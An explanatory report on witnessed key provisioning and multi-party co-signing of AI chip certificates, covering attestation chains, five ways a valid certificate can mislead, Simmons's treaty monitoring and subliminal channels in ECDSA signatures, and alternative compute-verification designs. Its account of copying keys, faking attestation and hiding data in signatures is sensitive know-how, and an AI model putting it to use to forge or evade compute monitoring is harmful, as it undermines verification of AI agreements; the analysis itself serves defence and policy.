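# Witnessed key provisioning and multi-party co-signing of AI chip certificates

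## What a chip certificate says and five ways it can mislead

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running machine-learning models. Recent data-center chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker, each carry a unique secret key and a certificate in which NVIDIA vouches for that key. A chip can use these to identify itself to a remote computer and report what software it is running. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could use such reports to check which chips a rival holds and what it does with them. But a report is only as trustworthy as the certificate behind it, and the chipmaker normally signs the certificate alone, at a site under some government's jurisdiction. In witnessed key provisioning, inspectors from other parties watch the factory put the keys into the chips. Under multi-party co-signing, a certificate is valid only if parties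 besides the chipmaker have also signed it.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Both arrangements rely on public-key cryptography, in which the holder of a private key keeps it secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve as the signature scheme for the equipment that links the GPUs in GB200 racks. In this scheme, the private key is a whole number d, which should be chosen at random from about 2³⁸⁴ possibilities. The public key is a point Q = dG on a published curve, where G is a fixed point that everyone uses and dG means d copies of G added together using the curve's addition rule. Computing Q from d is quick, but the scheme is safe only as long as computing d from Q is impractical and nobody but the key's holder has d.

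To sign a message, the holder of d runs a formula on the message and d to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and Q can run a second formula, which succeeds only if the signature was made with d and the message has not changed since. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of d signed exactly this message, but not who or what that holder is.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or thing, and it is useful to anyone who already trusts the signer. A chip's device certificate ties a public key to a genuine chip with a particular model and serial number. The matching private key, called the device key, is inside the chip. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, describes the fields of its device certificate in *Device Attestation*. They include the public key, a device identifier, the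 issuer's name, the time at which the factory personalized the chip, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the first software the chip runs. The expiry field is set to the last second of the year 9999, which is the standard way to indicate that a certificate never expires.

A chipmaker issues device certificates through a chain of authorities that starts with its most important key, the root key. Checkers hold the root key's certificate in advance. The root key signs a certificate for a lower authority, that authority signs one for the next, and the last authority signs the certificates for the chips. Certificate authorities commonly keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. An HSM makes it hard for a dishonest employee to steal the key, but it cannot check whether the statements it signs are true. An operator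 with the right credentials can have it sign a certificate for a chip that does not exist.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a chip's signed report of its identity and the software it is running, which someone elsewhere checks. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the purpose is to learn whether the other end of a connection is in an intended operating state.

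When NVIDIA manufactures the H100, a GPU that many data centers use for AI, it writes the device key into the silicon by setting tiny one-time fuses. The newer Blackwell chips use the same arrangement, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that their key is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". The fullest outside account of what happens next is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The researchers intercepted the certificates and reports as they passed through NVIDIA's software, and describe a chain of five certificates.

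| Certificate | Whose key it covers | Who signs it | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | The root authority itself | The checker's own copy |
| Model | The authority for this GPU model | The root authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies single chips | The model authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | One chip (the device key) | The provisioner authority | The GPU |
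| Attestation | The same chip (a second key, for signing reports) | The device key | The GPU |

The last row depends on how the H100 signs reports. It uses an attestation key rather than its device key, deriving the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Anyone who gets hold of the device key can therefore certify an attestation key of their own making and use it to sign whatever report they like.

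The checker is a program that runs either on the same server as the chip or at a remote service. Before querying the chip, it generates a random number, which is 256 bits long in the eight-GPU sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*. The chip has to sign this number along with its report. Without the number, an owner could record one clean report, change the software and replay the old report at every later check.

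The checker then fetches the certificates. It discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. Starting from the device certificate, it checks each signature up to the root, and it queries an NVIDIA online service to learn whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If these checks pass, it requests the report. Gu and colleagues found 64 records in it, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The checker verifies the report's signature, downloads from NVIDIA the expected hashes for approved firmware and drivers, and compares the two lists. A match shows that the software is a version NVIDIA has listed, but doesn't show that the version is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a software hash means something only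 once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

NVIDIA thus supplies the root certificate, the revocation status and the list of correct hashes. Using another company's attestation service does not necessarily change this. Intel's service, for example, verifies the evidence from the server's main processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for verification.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an NVIDIA white paper, says that a server at first has "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors", and that attestation confirms the vendors "did the right thing". This is reasonable for a bank that rents GPUs from a cloud company, because the bank trusts NVIDIA and can rely on it to check the cloud company. A government that worries about NVIDIA or the US government doesn't get the same assurance, because everything it can check depends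 on the party it doubts.

*RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), a draft of the IETF's internet standard on attestation, defines an endorsement as a statement in which some entity, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the integrity of a device's signing capability. A treaty partner that relies on such a statement is trusting that there is a physical chip, that its circuits follow the agreed design, that the factory made the key unpredictably and kept no copy, and that the chip will keep protecting the key from whoever later owns the chip. The checker observes none of this. It receives strings of bits over a wire, and a laptop with the same private keys could send the same strings.

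### Five ways a valid certificate can mislead

Several parties could make one of those assumptions false. The chipmaker designs the chip and controls the root key. The fab manufactures the silicon, and a test house may test, package and provision the chip. Provisioning is the step in which a chip receives or creates its device key and its certificate is issued. The host state, meaning the government with power over these firms, can compel them in secret. Later owners have physical possession of the chip for years.

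The first failure is a *copied key*, meaning that somebody outside the chip holds its device key. Suppose a factory machine generates the keys, loads one into each chip and secretly keeps a copy of them all. Whoever has the copies can sign reports from other hardware, and an inspector will take them for reports from the real chip. The chipmaker or a test house that runs the machine could do this, and a host state could order either to hand over the keys. A fab could also do it if provisioning happens there. OpenTitan allows its makers to inject keys from such a machine instead of having each chip generate its own, so keeping the copies is the only dishonest step added to an ordinary factory method. A state could use the copied keys to fake good behavior by its own chips, or to forge evidence of cheating by chips it had sold to a rival.

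A *predictable key* is a device key made with too little randomness, so an outsider can work it out and gain the same power without stealing a file. Suppose a faulty random-number generator can produce only 2³² different keys, about 4.3 billion. An attacker can compute the public key for each candidate until one matches the public key in the certificate. The chipmaker may cause this by a design mistake, the fab by weakening the circuit, and the test house by setting up its key-generating machine badly. A host state could also press any of them to do it on purpose. Intent is hard to establish because a deliberate weakness can look just like a bug.

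With a *certificate without a chip*, the key sits in software or in some other device. For example, an operator at the provisioning station could generate a key pair on a laptop and submit the public key as if it came from a new GPU. Once the authority signs it, the laptop can attest as an H100 that was never built. A state could use such certificates to make a declared data center look full while the real chips ran elsewhere. Anyone who can obtain a signature from the last authority in the chain could arrange this, and some of those people may work outside headquarters. For a security component in its switch trays, NVIDIA lists a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and authorities for each manufacturing facility that certify the devices directly. The provisioner authority in the H100's chain has the same position as these facility authorities. The chipmaker, the operator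 of a provisioning site, and the host state of either could therefore obtain certificates for chips that don't exist. A later owner could do so only by stealing an authority's key or credentials.

An *altered chip* is a real chip that differs from the agreed design, though its key may still be secret. For example, the fab could add a small circuit that, on a hidden command, makes the chip report approved software while it runs something else. Every signature would still check out, but the report would be false whenever somebody sent the command. The 64 hashes would not reveal the change, because they cover firmware and settings, and the suspect hardware computes them. The chipmaker could make such a change in the design files and the fab could make it in production, with or without an order from the host state. A test house has fewer ways to alter a chip, though it might leave open a debugging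 port that the design requires it to close. An owner would have to rework chips one at a time.

The last failure, an *extracted key*, requires no wrongdoing at the factory. After the sale, an owner, perhaps with a state's laboratories behind it, opens the package of one chip and reads out the device key with laboratory equipment, destroying the chip in the process. The owner can then use the key to sign reports from an ordinary server until somebody finds out and revokes the certificate. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as outside what NVIDIA's protection covers. Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the package, which they call technically challenging and very likely to ruin the silicon. Those obstacles should reassure a cloud customer more than a treaty partner, because a government with tens of thousands of chips can sacrifice a few.

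In all five cases, the checker sees what looks like a valid certificate. But the causes differ, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, a better random-number generator prevents predictable keys but not phantom chips. Any provisioning step is best judged by which of the five problems it prevents and whom it protects against.

### Watching and signing

A witness is a person or instrument that observes provisioning, or a session where somebody creates or uses an important signing key, on behalf of a party that does not trust the operator. An inspector who sees an operator submit a key from a laptop can report it, and the inspector's government can protest. But the certificate remains valid, and checkers everywhere will accept it, unless the chipmaker agrees to revoke it.

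A co-signer is a party other than the chipmaker whose signature a device certificate needs before anyone accepts it. If the co-signer refuses to sign, the chip has no usable certificate. But a remote co-signer receives only a public key and a serial number, which look the same whether they come from a GPU or a laptop. It can limit the number of phantom chips by counting requests and refusing to sign more certificates than it and the chipmaker have agreed on, but it cannot tell whether a key has been copied. To refuse for a good reason, it needs information from the factory floor, and a witness is one way to get it.

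Some products already allow a second party's certificate, but this is not co-signing. The second party has no veto, because a checker that follows the chipmaker's chain will still accept a chip that nobody else has signed for. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, customers can load their own certificate chains into spare slots on the ConnectX-9 network chip, beside the factory's. OpenTitan likewise lets a chip's owner endorse one of the chip's keys under the owner's own authority. The separate security chips on NVIDIA's boards don't allow a second party's certificate, since NVIDIA supports only attestation certificates that lead back to its own root.

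Co-signing requires changing the checker's rule so that the chipmaker's signature alone is no longer enough. The parties may add separate signatures or jointly produce a single one (a threshold signature). Either way, a co-signer's veto works only with checkers that apply the new rule. An inspectorate that required the extra signature could reject a chip without it, but a cloud customer running NVIDIA's standard software would not notice that it was missing. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about attestation in general: a checker that only logs results where nobody looks has no effect on security.

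## Deciding what rival states need from the factory

Before the parties to an agreement choose co-signers or send inspectors to a factory, they must decide who needs to be convinced of what. The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked for years on how two hostile governments could rely on the same monitoring equipment. His solution was an early form of co-signing, but it depended on an assumption that nobody can make about an AI chip.

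### A monitoring station that neither side trusts

Under a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) might place seismometers on the territory of another (the host) to detect underground explosions. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons assumes that both countries will cheat if they can. The host could alter the readings or replay a recording from a quiet day. The monitor could use the equipment to send home military secrets, or fabricate a reading of an explosion. Third parties, such as an arbiter or the treaty's other members, may have to decide which of the two is lying.

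The monitor needs to know that each reading came from the instrument unchanged. The host needs to see everything that leaves its territory, and an arbiter needs evidence neither side could have faked.

In one early approach, the station and the monitor shared a secret key. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the station adds an agreed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. In his example, 16 zeros follow a 48-bit reading. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it if the zeros are there. A host that invents a message without the key has a 1 in 2¹⁶ chance (about 1 in 65,000) of producing the zeros.

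But the host can't read an encrypted message, and the monitor can't give the host the key in advance, because the same key is used to both decrypt and create messages. The compromise was to give the host the key for each message right after the exchange, so the host learned what the station had sent only when it was too late to stop the message. Simmons warned that this could be an unacceptable risk if the message was long.

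Public-key cryptography removed the delay. The station encrypts each message with a private key, and the host has the matching public key from the start. The host can read each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one.

But if the monitor supplied the station's private key, it may have kept a copy, which it could use to forge a reading of an explosion. The host would deny the reading, and the arbiter would have no way to tell who was right. A buyer of AI chips has a similar problem if the factory may have copied the device keys.

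Simmons's 1988 solution chains together two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. A reading counts only if it passes all of them, so each party has to trust only the channel it supplied. An undetectable forgery would require every party to collude. No party can discredit the record alone, either. If the host published its own key and then claimed that anyone could have forged the old readings, the monitor's channel would still authenticate them. Everyone can read all the data throughout.

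Co-signing applies the same rule to certificates. However, Simmons assumed a working data acquisition system and dealt only with manipulation of its output. With an AI chip, the parties dispute much of what he assumed, since an altered chip can sign false reports. Simmons's parties also each contributed part of the equipment, whereas a co-signer adds a signature to a chip that someone else built.

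Treaty engineers later used public keys in practical equipment. Sandia's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) described an authentication module for two-party and multi-party treaties. Its *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the test-ban network. A later device, the Red Box, is closer to what AI monitoring would need, since the host there would have more to hide than seismic readings. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, the device combines secret and public keys so that the host can review the data and black out parts, while the monitor can still be confident that the rest is authentic.

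### Hidden messages in valid signatures

The host's demand to see everything that leaves is harder to meet than it looks, because a message can decrypt to the expected text and still carry a second message. Simmons noticed this in a plan for counting American missiles, according to ScienceBlogs (2018), which draws on an account he wrote about 20 years later. The US would have shuffled 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union never knew which sites to attack. A sealed unit at each site would report whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module inside the unit would authenticate the report. The Soviet Union could then count the missiles without locating them.

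Simmons realized that the module could hide extra bits in its answers. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 sites apart, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The US National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The US never used the shuffling scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. One reader of the blog doubts parts of this history, including which missile it concerned, but the mathematics in Simmons's 1985 paper doesn't depend on the story.

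In the simplest version, the device has two secret encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same text under the same public key. The host decrypts a message, finds the reading it expected and forwards the message. The monitor works out which key the device used and learns one extra bit.

Digital signatures have room for much more. In the scheme that Taher Elgamal proposed in the 1980s, the signer has a private key u and picks a fresh random number r for every signature. The signer computes the first half of the signature, x, from r, and then finds the second half, y, by solving

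m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

where m is the message, p is a public prime number, and "mod p − 1" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p − 1. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, without learning u or r. But someone who knows u can rearrange the equation to recover r. The signer can therefore use a secret message as r, and everyone else sees an ordinary signature.

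ECDSA, which NVIDIA lists for its switch equipment, also needs a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone with the private key can recover that number in a similar way. On the P-384 curve, the number is about 384 bits long. An altered chip could therefore hide a complete 256-bit encryption key in one signed report, and anyone with a copy of the signing key could extract it. The state that owns the data center could inspect every outgoing report and find nothing wrong. A buyer therefore has reason to worry about copied keys even if it doesn't object to inspections.

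### What AI proposals ask of the factory

Governments have only begun to talk about checking each other's AI development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a new AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments as a key result of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but the US had issued no parallel statement when the article appeared. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recounts that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies called on the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

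In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into specific claims that each could check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which they say vary in maturity, and how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing, and that public authorities and industry will need to be involved. Asking a country to allow foreign staff inside a chip factory would be a large request at this stage of talks.

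*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which would give each AI chip a guarantee processor protected by a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would make verifiable statements about what the chip has done or will do. An international body would set the design standard, oversee production and keep a registry of chips.

The body could start from an existing security design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs would be good enough, because chipmakers build them for lower stakes and rush them to market. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan avoid some of these problems, but a suspicious state might still fear a weakness that nobody can find afterwards. The rival states could instead design the parts together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to insert a backdoor.

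If the states can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. This is close to Simmons's chain, since each bloc needs to trust only its own part. Other countries could rely on the device as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding. The added security overhead might be tolerable, and Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rise from 5% to 10%. But something has to compare the two outputs, and both blocs have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc, and leave the details of connecting the processors to others.

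For production, Aarne and Petrie want continuous camera coverage and, for example, one person from each major bloc on site at all times. Where feasible, fabrication machines would be locked to the approved design, and making anything else would require authorization from the international body's representative. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, at a test facility chosen at random for each chip. Chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Testers would examine a small random sample of finished devices in detail, and each customer would receive a random mix so that nobody could deliberately buy a compromised batch. Aarne and Petrie would also publish the whole procedure and reward chosen groups, including intelligence agencies, for defeating it.

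To get altered chips past all these checks, an attacker would have to modify several machines unnoticed, rig the routing so that the altered chips reached a complicit test facility, and hope that the final sampling missed them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even an imperfect version would probably make production a harder target than other parts of the system. Their conclusion is persuasive for altered chips, because each layer checks the hardware differently.

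A copied key would get past several of those layers, because the chip would still match the agreed design, pass every functional test and look correct in detailed images. Routing chips randomly among test facilities would limit the damage. If one of four equally busy facilities secretly copied the keys it loaded, it would have about a quarter of the total. However, sending chips to an outside tester gives another party access to them when the factory may be installing keys.

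The production measures also leave much of the certificate process unspecified. Aarne and Petrie don't say whether a guarantee processor would generate its own key or receive one from a machine, or who would run that machine. They don't list the screens and records that a bloc's representative in the building could see, or say whether the representative could halt the line during provisioning. They also don't say who would hold the keys that sign certificates, whether a certificate would need signatures from more than one bloc, or what would happen to a finished chip if one bloc refused to sign.

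In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat security features inside AI chips as one of six ways to verify an agreement. They note that this approach has severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers, and that states may have to replace insecure chips. They call for well-vetted open-source designs for tamper protection and secure boot (which makes a chip start only with approved software), which leading AI chips would then adopt. They also want a method for comparing a scan of a finished chip with the code that describes its circuits. The scan would help detect altered chips, and the tamper protection would help prevent key extraction, but neither would reveal that somebody had copied a key before the chip left the factory.

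### What each party must learn, hide and stop

In Simmons's problem, the host is the same country throughout, but with AI chips the roles change when the chip is sold. While the chip is in the factory, the government there is the host, and the buyer's government is the monitor that wants to know whether anybody copied the key. Once the chip is in a data center abroad, the buyer's government becomes the host, and the chipmaker's government wants to know whether the chip's reports are true. Both governments have to be able to trust the same device key, although each has controlled the chip for part of its life.

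What the governments need also depends on how they will use the certificates. If an agreement only limits the number of chips, each certificate has to stand for one real chip, so the main worry is a certificate without a chip. If the governments also rely on each chip's reports about its software, all five failures matter.

The table below lists plausible demands for an agreement of the second kind. It assumes the factory is in the chipmaker's home state. If a company in another country makes or packages the chips, that country shares many of the home state's interests.

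| Party | Must learn | Must keep secret | Must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Whether every certificate in its name belongs to a chip it made | Circuit designs, the share of chips that fail, customer orders, its signing keys | Certificates for chips it did not make; inspectors who copy its designs |
| Chipmaker's home state | How many chips the rival has, and whether their reports are true | Its military and intelligence uses of chips | Spying by foreign inspectors; forged evidence against its own data centers |
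| Rival state that buys the chips | Whether anyone outside the chip has its key, and whether the chip matches the agreed design | Its AI models, training data and code | Hidden messages in reports; forged reports in its chips' names; one-sided cancellation of its certificates |
| Treaty body | Whether certificates match real chips, with evidence that third parties can check | What its inspectors learn about each party; which chips it will sample next | Certificates for chips that its witnesses have not counted |

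Some of these demands conflict. A witness has to count the rejects as well as the good chips to make sure that supposedly defective chips don't leave the factory unrecorded. But the two counts together reveal the factory's yield (the share of chips that work), which the chipmaker wants to hide. The parties could let the witness see the yield under strict confidentiality rules. They could instead have the factory destroy the rejects in front of the witness, but the witness could still count them.

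The veto creates a bigger conflict. The rival state wants to block certificates for phantom chips, but the same power would let it hold up genuine chips over an unrelated quarrel. Simmons's channels were parts of a machine, which could authenticate each reading without a government's approval. A co-signing government may have to decide on every batch, and the chipmaker loses money while it waits. A workable agreement therefore needs a list of valid reasons for refusal and a way to challenge any refusal based on other reasons.

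The treaty body's demand for evidence also affects what witnesses must record. If only the rival's inspector reports that an operator certified a key from a laptop, the home state can accuse the inspector of lying. A recording that both sides signed at the time would be more useful to an arbiter because, as Simmons argued, neither side could have forged it alone.

### The case for doing without trusted chips

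Witnesses and co-signers would be a poor use of effort if states could verify an agreement without trusting the chips. Cankaya proposes a way to do this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He urges researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. He notes that nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope.

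His design treats the AI chips as untrusted and monitors the data going in and out of them. It can be built from equipment already on the market and added to existing data centers.

1. A fiber splitter, a passive piece of fused glass that both sides can inspect, copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device from the inspecting state, called a network tap, computes hashes of this traffic and sends only the hashes out.
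2. The inspected state computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. It can therefore see whether the tap has sent anything else. It also keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce them.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off group of computers inside its own facility.
4. Each side has its own trusted computer there. Both computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI computation that supposedly produced them, and look for violations of the agreement. A result leaves the facility only if the two computers agree.

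The second step also guards against the hidden messages that Simmons found. Each piece of data has only one correct hash, so the tap has no random number in which to hide a message. The inspected state also retransmits the tap's signal through its own equipment, which removes messages hidden in the timing or the light. The inspecting state receives a copy of the retransmitted signal to confirm that the hashes are unchanged.

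The number of checks can be small. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, however many records there are. This assumes that a check always recognizes a false record, which is hard to guarantee when the rule concerns the purpose of a computation.

Cankaya thinks the added equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a design that has not been built, and the equipment is only part of the cost. Each data center would need a guarded perimeter, a record of everyone who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals. Operators would have to run their AI systems in a way that another computer could reproduce exactly. The states would also need a procedure for handling results that don't match,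 since a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. With witnessed provisioning, much of the work takes place at the factories, whereas Cankaya's design needs guards and equipment at every monitored data center for as long as the agreement lasts.

Even so, he has the better argument about the chips already in use. Nobody can go back and witness how those chips got their keys. He also notes that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, while a treaty might need verification within weeks or months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment.

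But the taps can't reveal a data center that the inspecting state doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers and collections of chips as a separate part of verification. A count at the factory helps with that search because inspectors then know how many chips they should be able to find. The count doesn't depend on trusting a chip's reports about its software, but a certificate can still support it by letting an inspector test whether a chip in a rack has the key that belongs to its serial number.

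Trusted chips would also be worth having where guards and taps are impractical. A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors stay at a military site, and guarding a few chips in each of a thousand small offices would be expensive. Trusted chips would be useful, too, for rules that the chip itself has to enforce. Cankaya's system checks records for violations afterwards, while Aarne and Petrie want devices that could refuse to run a forbidden computation. Trusted chips may also help where accuracy matters most, since Baker and colleagues expect that features inside chips could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error. However, they think people will probably be able to circumvent both these features and external devices until research has advanced a good deal.

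The two approaches can also support each other. Cankaya accepts hardware signing keys as an extra defense, as long as nothing depends on them alone. A state could rely on taps and guards for its existing data centers while witnesses begin work on the next generation of chips. They would have to start well before anyone relied on the results, because a factory sets an H100-style key in fuses only once, and no inspector can later tell whether someone copied it then.

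## Choosing how the chip gets its secret key

How easily a factory can keep a copy of a device key depends on where the key comes from. Richardson (2026) describes three basic methods that manufacturers use, without ranking them, in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, a document from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the body that writes internet standards. The factory can make the key and inject it into the chip, the factory and the chip can both derive the key from a shared seed, or the chip can make the key itself. For a government that distrusts the chipmaker, the method its inspectors could watch most closely is also the one most open to copying.

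### Injected keys and shared seeds

In injection, a machine at the factory generates a key pair for each chip and requests a certificate from the certificate authority. It then writes the private key and certificate into the chip, often in the same step as the first firmware. Because the machine can prepare keys and certificates in advance, the production line doesn't have to wait for the authority. According to OpenTitan, a provisioning appliance built around an HSM also generates good secrets much faster than an OpenTitan chip does.

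The machine that generates the keys and loads them onto the chips sits in a known room, so inspectors can examine its random-number generator before production starts, seal the case, log every key it makes and compare the log with the number of chips. They could even supply the machine. But they cannot confirm that nobody has copied the keys. A private key on the P-384 curve takes up 48 bytes, so the keys for a million chips fit into 48 megabytes, and copying them leaves the originals unchanged. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification for chip identities, forbids the machine to retain secrets after loading them, but witnesses would have to trust that it complies. If the inspectors supply the machine, the chipmaker likewise cannot be sure that they kept no copies.

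Richardson notes that a plant can shorten the opportunity for theft by installing each key immediately and never storing it, although the production line then has to wait again. In many cases the factory also cannot encrypt the private key over the last few centimeters of cable, because the chip has no key of its own yet. Anyone who taps the cable then gets the private key.

A shared seed moves the sensitive work away from the production line. The company that makes the silicon puts a secret number (the seed), typically at least 256 bits long, into each chip and sends a list of these seeds to the company that builds the finished product. When the chip first starts, it feeds its seed into a pseudorandom generator, which always turns the same seed into the same stream of numbers, and derives a key pair from the result. The product company derives the same key pair on its own computer, certifies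 the public key and destroys its copy of the private key. It can do this offline, even in another country.

Richardson regards the delivery of the seeds, often by courier, as the least secure step. A witness on the production line would not see this delivery. Two companies will also have held everything they need to copy the key, so the method suits firms that trust each other and want to keep secrets out of a busy factory.

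### Keys that the chip makes

A chip that generates its own key never has to release it. Caliptra, an open-source security block that chipmakers build into larger processors, is a good example of how little this leaves for a witness to see. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to its specification, which CHIPS Alliance (2024) maintains. In version 2.0, the factory can proceed as follows:

1. The factory's tester sets one bit in a register through the chip's test port.
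2. When the chip next starts, its permanent code confirms that the chip is still in manufacturing mode, reads 512 bits from an internal random-number generator and passes them to the circuit that controls the fuses.
3. The chip sets another bit to report that it has finished, and the factory burns the fuses.
4. The chip derives a key pair from the 512 bits and outputs a certificate request with the public key.
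5. The tester forwards the request to an HSM, which signs the certificate.

An inspector at the tester sees two status bits and a public key. The public key would look the same if the chip had computed its 512 bits from its serial number and a secret known to the designer. On-chip generation therefore removes the need to trust the factory's machine but makes security depend entirely on the circuit, which a dishonest chipmaker would have to alter to get the keys. The specification also lets the factory inject the 512 bits from outside, and nobody can tell from the public key which method the factory used.

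The last two steps could produce a certificate that doesn't belong to any chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that in Caliptra 1.0, somebody between the chip and the certificate authority could replace the chip's request with their own. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a sequence in which the chip attaches a tag that can't be computed without a particular secret, and the HSM checks the tag before signing. This should stop a dishonest technician at a test house, but not the chipmaker, which controls both ends of the exchange and could compute a valid tag for a request from a laptop.

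A physically unclonable function, or PUF, gives the chip a secret without storing one. In a common version, the chip reads a block of memory cells as it powers on. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on microscopic differences between its transistors, so every chip has its own pattern. Because a few cells come up differently each time, the chip saves correction data during setup. It later combines this data with an error-correcting code to recover exactly the same pattern, from which it derives its key. An attacker who examines the fuses of a switched-off chip under a microscope finds no key there, which makes extraction harder.

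The "unclonable" in "physical unclonable function" (PUF) refers to the silicon, not the number it produces. If the factory can read the PUF's raw pattern through the test port during setup, it can compute the key and copy it like any other. Richardson's 2025 draft of the *Taxonomy* listed PUFs as one source of the seeds that silicon makers share with their customers, but the 2026 version drops this. A witness sees the correction data and a public key, which are not enough to distinguish a real PUF from a circuit that returns numbers the designer chose.

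Richardson adds two variants in which a secure element, a separate chip designed never to release its keys, holds the key. The key pair may be generated in the supplier's factory, in which case witnesses would have to go there as well. A secure element also identifies only itself, and someone could move it to a different board unless the design ties it to one processor.

| Method | Copied key | Predictable key | Certificate without a chip |
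|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Easy for whoever runs the machine | Unlikely by accident, since inspectors can test the machine | Easy, but a count of keys and chips can reveal it |
| Shared seed | Easy for the silicon maker and its customer | Depends on how the silicon maker chose the seeds | Easy, because the customer can compute keys without the chips |
| Made on the chip | Needs an altered chip or an open test port | The main risk, by accident or design | Possible if somebody substitutes a request |
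| PUF | Needs an altered chip or a readable pattern | Possible if the cells favor 0 or 1 | Possible if somebody substitutes a request |

No method in the table protects against an altered chip. Choosing between injection and on-chip generation mostly means deciding whether to trust a machine that inspectors can see or a circuit that they can't. On-chip generation is still the better starting point for rival states, because copying the key then requires changing the hardware, which leaves evidence that inspectors could find.

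### Finding weak keys from the outside

Public keys alone can reveal something about how the secret keys were generated. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) studied many keys generated by smart cards from the chipmaker Infineon for RSA, an older signature scheme whose public key is the product of two secret prime numbers. They found a statistical pattern in the keys without taking apart a chip or its software. Infineon's software library had given the primes a specific structure, which greatly reduced the number of possible keys.

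Anyone with such a public key could compute the private key. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) estimates that the rented computing time would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. It also reports that an ordinary laptop can recognize a vulnerable key in microseconds. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the total might be a hundred to a thousand times higher. The affected products included Estonia's identity cards.

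The flaw had been in certified chips since at least 2012, so official security evaluations missed it for about five years. The error was in the step that turned random numbers into primes, not in the random-number generator, so an inspector who tested only the generator would have passed these chips.

AI chips that use ECDSA would not have had this particular problem, because almost any number works as an ECDSA private key and no primes are needed. The elliptic-curve keys from the same Infineon chips were sound. A weak random number generator can still be detected if it produces duplicate keys. If it can produce only 2³² different keys, there is an even chance that two chips in a group of about 77,000 share a key, and about a 99% chance in a group of 200,000. A co-signer that receives every public key can check for duplicates with very little computation.

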